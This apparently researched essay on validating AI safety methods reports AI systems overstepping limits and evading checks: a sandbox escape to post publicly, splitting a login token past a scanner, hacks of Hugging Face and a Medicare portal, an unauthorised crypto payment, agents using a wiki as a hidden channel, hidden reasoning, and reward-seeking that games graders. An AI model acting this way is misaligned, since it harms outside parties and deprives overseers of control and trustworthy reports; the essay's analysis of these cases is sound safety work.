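Their disagreement followed an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, it attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

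Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and backs them with realistic infrastructure, but it considers this insufficient and also relies on other evidence, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Learning what the grader wants

Ordinary training could lead a model to behave differently in tests than in real use. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to work out what the grader rewards will score as well as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the first kind a reward-seeker.

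To distinguish the two, the team changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The team then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. They used training documents instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognise the experiment from a prompt and change its behaviour.

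The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies,

$$\Delta = P(\text{break promise}\mid \text{grader rewards completion})-P(\text{break promise}\mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, trained for capabilities without any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

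The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to benefit it. A tester who checked only that condition would have concluded that further training had made the model more trustworthy.

The team found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while their choices between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

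The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and these results don't establish how the released o3 behaved, because OpenAI gives its products safety training. But they identify a way for both tests and training to fail. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what an alignment test rewards will pass it. If developers then find bad behaviour elsewhere and train against it, the model may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

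### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

The public can also be a grader. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

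The update had passed its pre-release tests. Scores on prepared test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the favourable numbers. The user trial was realistic, but it measured whether people liked the model, and an over-agreeable model is especially good at getting people to like it.

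OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block its release even without clear figures, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. It also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The GPT-5 system card reports that the model's score on a prepared sycophancy test was 0.052, down 64% from 0.145. In a sample of real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. The improvement on the test carried over to real use, which OpenAI could establish because it measured both.

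### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI described a different failure in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025 on the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

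A plausible explanation is that developers train models mostly on short conversations, while in a long conversation the model's next answer also depends on hundreds of earlier messages. The Gemini probes failed on long prompts for a similar reason. The remedy is harder to test with long conversations, because a realistic example may require weeks of messages with a distressed person.

By October 2025 OpenAI had updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports reliability above 95% in long conversations, on tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult. That figure can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people, so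 a failure in 1% of cases like these could affect about 12,000 people a week.

### Removing cyberattack material from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. This doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so it should work equally well in a test, a product and a long conversation. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Few other training interventions on a model this capable have a published effect size.

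The effect of the filtering looks modest, because the new model still scored 48 points higher than the previous model's 33%. The filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement Moonshot would otherwise have made. Much of hacking is understanding how software works and where it goes wrong, and a developer can't remove that knowledge from a model it sells to programmers.

The importance of a 9.5-point drop depends on how attackers use the model. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required ten consecutive steps, each as hard as an average test task and with no retries, the probability of success would fall from 37% to 12%. An attacker who needed only one step and could try it three times would succeed more than 99% of the time with either model. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances in the second case, because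 a model that lacks a technique will probably fail every time. The drop's importance also depends on which tasks the model can no longer do. Failing at the most difficult tasks could prevent serious attacks, but if the model fails only at routine ones, this would mostly inconvenience people who could look up the answer.

Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model further on the missing material using their own computers, where no runtime safeguard from Moonshot would prevent it. For a model with published weights, the more informative test would measure how much additional training it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%.

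## How a safety method can be validated in stages

Staged validation tries to find problems earlier. Google DeepMind found in offline tests that its probes failed on long prompts, while OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic only after releasing it to the public. A full sequence has seven stages: offline tests, replay of past traffic, shadow deployment, internal use, restricted release, randomised rollout, and general release with monitoring. Each stage has a rule for going on, stopping or going back.

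### Tests that users never see

An offline test runs the method on prepared cases. The testers know which cases are harmful, so they can directly measure how often the method misses harmful cases and how often it flags harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum explains that testing each safeguard alone helps locate weaknesses, while testing them together can expose faults that separate tests miss. Offline tests reveal little about how often each kind of case occurs in real use, and nothing about attacks that nobody thought to include.

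Testing a model that acts on its own may cause harm, unlike testing a filter offline. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test, and Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it access to the internet. Developers therefore have to check that the test environment is sealed before testing an agent in it.

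In a replay, the developer runs the method on records of past conversations. These records contain the real mix of languages, topics and lengths, and replaying them can reveal blind spots in the live filters, though some users may not want a company to keep their conversations. Replay suits filters better than training methods, because a filter can read an old conversation from start to finish. A retrained model can answer the user's first message, but the second message was a reply to the old model, so the conversation stops making sense once the two models' answers diverge.

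Shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for its Constitutional Classifiers, measures how much delay and computing the method adds under load, and how much traffic it flags. Missed attacks are much harder to count. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the filter misses 10% of those, reviewers would have to read about ten million unflagged exchanges to find one miss. The developer can instead plant known attacks in the traffic and count how many the filter flags, but this measures the miss rate only for those attacks. A shadow run also can't show how people respond to being blocked, because it doesn't block anyone.

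### Internal use is already a deployment

Next, employees use the system with the method switched on. They give the model long tasks and real tools, and they can report behaviour that merely seems odd. But there are too few of them to run into very rare failures, and they seldom try seriously to break the safeguards.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, gives good reasons to treat internal use as real deployment rather than a rehearsal for it. According to those sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it, so a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning may not notice when to stop.

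The harm can also reach people outside the company who never agreed to take part in a test. Mills attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to unreleased models. KTVU reports that OpenAI's AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, and that Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced it.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Restricting a model this way would also make internal use the last stage of validation. The developer would never get evidence from a large and varied public, but the model would still be working with the company's own code and computers.

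The checks on containment and monitoring should therefore come before internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the legislation would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

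### Releasing a method in steps

A restricted release gives the system to selected outside users, often starting with a few partners under strict monitoring agreements. Each new group brings tasks that employees would not have thought of. But the groups differ in so many ways that a higher failure rate in one may have causes other than the safety method.

Project Glasswing was the most prominent restricted release of 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.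 On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with conservatively tuned filters.

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but it was probably a weak test of the filters Fable 5 would need, because organisations that want to protect their software have little reason to attack a filter. The Amazon researchers' attack on Fable 5 soon exposed gaps in those filters. A restricted release can test resistance to attack only if some of the chosen users try to get past the safeguards.

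In a randomised rollout, the developer assigns accounts at random to the new method or the current one. Since the groups are otherwise alike on average, a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the method. This stage can reveal effects that depend on how users react, such as whether they rephrase a blocked question or give up. Extending a feature from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone also limits the harm from a faulty method, but without a comparison group the developer can't separate the method's effect from other changes over the same period. The comparison group can keep the existing safeguard, so randomisation doesn't require leaving anyone unprotected.

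General release extends the method to all remaining users, including the most determined attackers, and lasts long enough for them to adapt. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking detection performance, trends in attack sophistication and how often interventions succeed. Missed attacks remain hard to count, and there is no comparison group unless the developer keeps a small group of users without the new method.

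The stages differ in who could come to harm, and each needs its own reasons for stopping. The following rules are a reasonable starting point for a filter or a trained behaviour:

| Stage | Who could come to harm | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody, unless an agent can reach outside systems | Error rates above a limit set beforehand, or any escape from the test environment |
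| Replay | People whose private conversations testers read | Much higher error rates than offline, overall or for one language or profession |
| Shadow deployment | Users, who get no protection from the new method yet | Too many flags to act on, too much delay, or missed planted attacks |
| Internal use | Staff, and outsiders whose systems an agent can reach | Any serious unauthorised action, or activity that escaped monitoring |
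| Restricted release | Chosen users and the people they serve | A severe failure, or an attack that the developer cannot block |
| Randomised rollout | A known share of users | More harm with the new method than the old, beyond a preset margin |
| General release | Everyone, including people who never use the product | A spreading attack, or a rising failure rate |

Developers do sometimes stop work over safety concerns. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised such concerns, KTVU reports. Earlier that month, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported another such decision in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In KTVU's account, OpenAI was weighing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a judgement made at the time than a limit fixed in advance. Judgement is useful when something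 unforeseen happens, but it is easier to overrule than a written limit, especially late in an expensive launch.

A safety method may also have to repeat earlier stages. Probes generally need retraining for each new model version, so evidence about the old probe applies only partly to the new one. A developer that updates its models every few weeks can hardly repeat all seven stages each time. It could run each retrained probe through only the first three, which are quick, and repeat all seven when the model gains a new ability or a new kind of user.

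### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two measures that add checkpoints to this process. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but this delays development without adding a stage of testing.

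The release pause ends when evidence shows the filters are good enough, but neither Scripps News nor Tech Trenches mentions an error rate that would end it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the pretraining delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company decides when the work is ready. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking a release pause with no published target.

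*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which sets a 14-day wait and names a forbidden use but no test that the model must pass. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate given the danger of AI that improves itself. Lifland, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is less dismissive. His group's model suggests that applying such a wait to every advance would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and he sees some value in practising the technique.

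Those estimates cover how much the wait slows AI development. Its value for validation depends on what Anthropic does during the two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to find an attack like the one on Fable 5, but too short to find failures that build up over months. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency extend it.

It would be more logical to end the wait when the model passes agreed tests, but people would argue about whether it had passed. Lifland thinks such disputes over blocking a model are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment science. A fixed period at least has a clear end, and could serve as a minimum alongside the tests.

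### How a demonstration differs from a product launch

A demonstration is a trial at or near full scale, run mainly to learn whether a method works at that scale, so even a clear negative result is useful. Companies launch products to get people to use them, but a launch can also serve as a demonstration if the developer fixes a question in advance, includes a comparison group, sets a stopping rule, and publishes the results, including failures.

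The question has to name the outcome, the users and the size of improvement that would matter. One such question is whether the new probe halves the rate at which the model gives usable help with cyberattacks to users of the coding product. Without a question this specific, the team can choose its measure after seeing the results. If a method has no effect on any of 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

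The comparison group helps separate the method's effect from unrelated changes. Attacks may fall because a popular jailbreak stopped working or because students went on holiday. A team that only compared this month with last month would wrongly credit its filter for the drop.

A stopping rule sets when the trial ends, both for harm and for apparent success. Teams are tempted to check the results every day and stop once they look good, which raises the risk of a false success. With ten evenly spaced checks, each using a 5% significance threshold, that risk rises to about 19%. Statistical methods can correct for repeated checks, but the team has to choose one before the trial starts. The rule for harm can be much simpler, since a single severe event may be enough to stop the trial.

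Publication matters because companies tend to announce what worked. Suppose 40 companies try the same useless filter. On average, one will see a statistically significant improvement by chance, and if the other 39 publish nothing, the public record will contain one success and no failures. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug trials have public registries, independent safety boards and compulsory publication, none of which is standard for AI. Details of a failed filter could help attackers, but a developer can publish the error rates first and the method of attack after fixing the filter.

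### How many cases a test needs

A safety method that never fails in a test may still fail in use, and the number of trials limits how much reassurance the test can give. If a method fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

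By the statistical rule of three, bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

Anthropic's review of its 141,000 evaluation runs shows how easily a smaller test can miss a serious problem. If each of the three breaches came from one run, the breach rate was about one in 47,000. A tester who ran 5,000 similar evaluations would have had a 90% chance of seeing no breach, and could then have concluded only that the rate was probably below one in 1,700.

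Comparing two methods takes far more cases. Let $p_1$ be the failure rate with the current method and $p_2$ the rate with the new one. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a drop from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000, the formula gives about 4.7 million cases per group.

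| Failure rate | Trials without failure to rule out a higher rate | Cases per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 47 million |

In every row, the last column corresponds to about 47 expected failures with the current method and 23 or 24 with the new one. The information comes from the failures, and collecting enough of them takes millions of successes. No responsible developer would wait for 47 catastrophes, so for the worst harms a trial has to count milder and more common events, such as attempts to get past a sandbox. However, a method that halves the attempts may not halve the catastrophes, and sample size calculations can't show whether it does.

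The question determines what counts as a case, and for a filter's miss rate, each case is an attack. If one exchange in a million is an attack, a service with 100 million exchanges a day receives 100 attacks a day. Showing that a new filter cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 attacks per group. Collecting enough for both groups would take only about nine days if the developer could identify every attack, including those that both filters miss.

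Large services can supply enough exchanges for the other calculations. The same service handles three million exchanges in about 45 minutes, but a person or an automatic grader must judge whether each one was a failure. If an automatic grader misses half of the failures and finds none, the result supports an upper bound of only $6/n$ on the failure rate. If it wrongly flags one good exchange in 10,000, reviewers will have 300 false reports to read.

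Trials with skilled people are much more expensive. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that 3,000 well-funded teams would have to try and fail for a developer to be 95% confident that fewer than one such team in 1,000 could misuse a model. At about $1 million per team, that would cost $3 billion. The essay also proposes 300,000 attempts by amateurs, to bound their success rate at one in 100,000. It notes that Gandalf, an online game about tricking a chatbot, has attracted more than a million sessions. But the essay assumes there are 100,000 such amateurs in the world, so even within that bound, one could succeed and tell the rest.

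### Correlated cases and hostile users

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, and real ones are not. A person who sets off a false alarm today will probably ask something similar tomorrow. Test prompts that a language model wrote from one template share the template's blind spots. A common correction divides the number of cases by a design effect:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

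Here $m$ is the number of cases from each user or template, and $\rho$ measures how alike those cases are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ is 0.1, three million exchanges from 30,000 users, at 100 each, carry as much information as about 275,000 independent exchanges. If no failures are found, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about one in 92,000, rather than one in a million. With the same $m$ and $\rho$, a trial that assigns whole accounts would need about 51 million cases per group instead of 4.7 million. The correction is only a rough guide for very rare events, but it shows why a thousand more users add more information than many more messages from the same ones.

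Some failures affect all users at once, because every copy of a model has the same weights and an error in the software around the filter can disable it for everyone. Three million trials in one day give little protection against a faulty update the next day. Spreading a trial over several weeks, languages and software versions helps, but the developer still needs a fast way to restore the previous version.

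Hostile users break the assumption more thoroughly, because they look for failures on purpose. Suppose a filter fails on one in a million randomly chosen prompts. An ordinary user will almost certainly never find a prompt that gets through. An attacker who uses a program to make a million independent attempts has a 63% chance of finding one, and a clever attacker needs far fewer attempts. The attacker and anyone who reads about the prompt can then reuse it, so the failure rate for that group is close to 100% even though the filter hasn't changed.

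Attackers can also spoil a randomised trial. Someone with several accounts can find out which group has the weaker filter and move there, or discover an attack in one group and use it in the other. Checking identities makes this harder, and assigning whole organisations to groups instead of single accounts helps a little.

For these reasons, developers should measure resistance to attack by how much skill, time and money the first successful attack takes, rather than by a failure rate. The Frontier Model Forum says that, to avoid overestimating how hard an attack is, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, such as higher request limits or even the model's weights. The other useful measure is how long the developer takes to notice and block an attack once people begin sharing it.

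## The case for leaving validation to developers

Every stage after the offline tests needs something a developer has, such as a store of past conversations, live traffic or staff with access to unreleased models. The simplest conclusion is that developers should run the tests themselves and decide when a method is good enough. OpenAI has supplied most of the premises for this view, and the US administration endorsed the conclusion in September 2026.

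### What developers have and outsiders lack

OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on the newest models and a lot of computing power, and that much safety work has to be closely tied to building and deploying those models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the best example of developer-run validation, fit this description. OpenAI made this argument while giving $7.5 million to a fund for independent researchers, and it concedes that developers have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. But the inquiry it has in mind is mainly conceptual and theoretical, and such work seldom needs real user traffic.

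Real traffic can provide evidence missing from prepared tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. Because the model writes only one answer, the conversation can't diverge from the record as it would in a longer replay. An automatic grader counted the bad answers, and after release they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

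In the 13 cases compared, the rate of some disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Models in the simulation also suspected they were being tested about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

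### Iterative deployment

OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases gradually more capable systems, watches what goes wrong, and uses the lessons to make the next system safer. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that assumption, caution meant holding systems back, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2. The company now expects continuous progress, in which failures in current systems help it anticipate failures in later ones, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

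Its most detailed example comes from internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only on Slack. It instead followed a public benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, so it restored limited access.

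It is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for the split token beforehand. Still, the doctrine works only if early failures are small enough to recover from and the developer notices them in time to change the next system. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). As Brundage reads it, the doctrine requires somebody else to show that a method doesn't work, whereas staged validation requires the developer to show that it does before going on.

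### Self-policing and the cost of delay

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely (CNBC, 2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls, put a team in charge of them, bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee review the findings. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it, though its text does leave room for turning the steps into law later.

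Trump argues that regulation would stifle a technology in which the United States leads, according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*. Mandatory phases could also delay safeguards along with models, which is a more awkward problem for their advocates. A rule requiring 60 days of trials before any change to a safeguard would have delayed Anthropic's repair to the filters on Claude Fable 5, leaving the hole open or the product offline during the trials. Regulators could exempt urgent repairs, but developers would then have a reason to call every change urgent.

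Fixed requirements would also favour large incumbents. A service with 100 million exchanges a day needs less than an hour of traffic to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, but one with 10,000 a day needs 300 days. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposes on OpenAI's behalf that safety requirements should apply only to the handful of well-resourced companies at the frontier.

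Another remedy would be to loosen the requirement for services with less traffic. If the small service only had to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, it could finish in three days. At that rate it would have one failure a day, while the large service, at one in a million, would have 100. This would work reasonably well for filters and chat behaviour, but not for agents in development, which can break into other people's computers before they have any customers.

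### Whether outsiders could study the same evidence

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing the names from a conversation doesn't always hide who wrote it, so developers have a good reason not to hand over their logs. But outsiders may not need the logs. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only overall rates. An outside team could write the grader's instructions and have the developer run them on the same data, so that only the totals left the company. The outsiders would still need a way to check that the developer had used the right model and a fair sample.

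Public data can replace some private traffic too. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new final answers. The resulting rates of misbehaviour differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by a factor of three to four on average. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, even these rough estimates can distinguish a common failure from a rare one. The estimates were only slightly worse overall when the grader worked without the models' written reasoning, as an outsider's grader usually would have to.

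The public substitute was much less accurate for agents. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Only OpenAI could find this out, because the comparison needed its private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public datasets against their own data in this way, which would show outsiders how far to trust the public data without exposing anyone's conversations.

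Privacy matters less for the agent failures that alarmed governments in 2026, because many of them happened during internal training and evaluation. Logs from that work mainly record what a model did on tasks its developer had set, so they contain few customer secrets.

The security argument is that every additional person with access to a powerful model adds to the risk that a copy will be stolen or leaked. Assessors can reduce that risk by working inside the developer's systems. ITPro reports that OpenAI's November agreements let four evaluators get model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Security is therefore a reason to limit and vet outside assessors, though OpenAI evidently doesn't think it requires excluding them.

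### Who benefits from a safeguard

Developers have commercial reasons to make some safeguards work. A business that finds an AI agent deleting its files will look for another supplier, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes automatic safety alerts for customers who build software on its models. Harmed users can also sue, and so can states. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a Florida suit alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The incentive to protect users is still imperfect, since many people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though it served them badly.

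The case for leaving validation to developers is weaker when the harm falls on someone who never bought the product. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm to third parties. If the developer would bear a fifth of that harm through damages and lost sales, the safeguard saves it $6 million, and a developer that considers only its own costs won't pay for it. Lawsuits can raise that fraction, but only if the victim discovers the harm and can trace it to the developer.

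### OpenAI's record in 2026

Critics of self-policing point above all to the attack on Hugging Face in July. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, according to Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026). The company later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

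Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model considered several times whether it was ethical to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it, then did so. The automatic grader didn't consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct, so using such a grader in training would reward models for getting around the block.

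On 26 June, another model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. OpenAI discovered this in September, when Lehane was already describing safeguards for the successor model, GPT-6 Astra. Delays like this are a serious problem for iterative deployment, because developers may learn a lesson from one model too late to apply it to the next.

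The Australian case shows that a developer's own records matter but aren't enough. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government's systems didn't detect it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, but it didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Australian authorities took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

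OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its review found that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had broken the law.

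California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair competition by developing and testing models without proper safeguards. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, more than the company had publicly disclosed. It wants damages and a court order barring such conduct. No court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. It also said it had notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and published both its own technical report and an independent one. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it was singled out.

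### Whether developers publish bad news

Developers do publish some negative results. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. They reported that the data didn't support it. Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls a search tool just to do arithmetic. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, an essay by a veteran verification engineer, calls OpenAI's July reports on Hugging Face and the long-running model "unusually candid".

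However, a poor forecast does a company little damage, and OpenAI already had a fix to describe when it reported on the long-running model. It was less forthcoming about agents that took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode. The company said it hadn't disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI then published a framework for reporting such cases, but it wrote the criteria itself and could change them.

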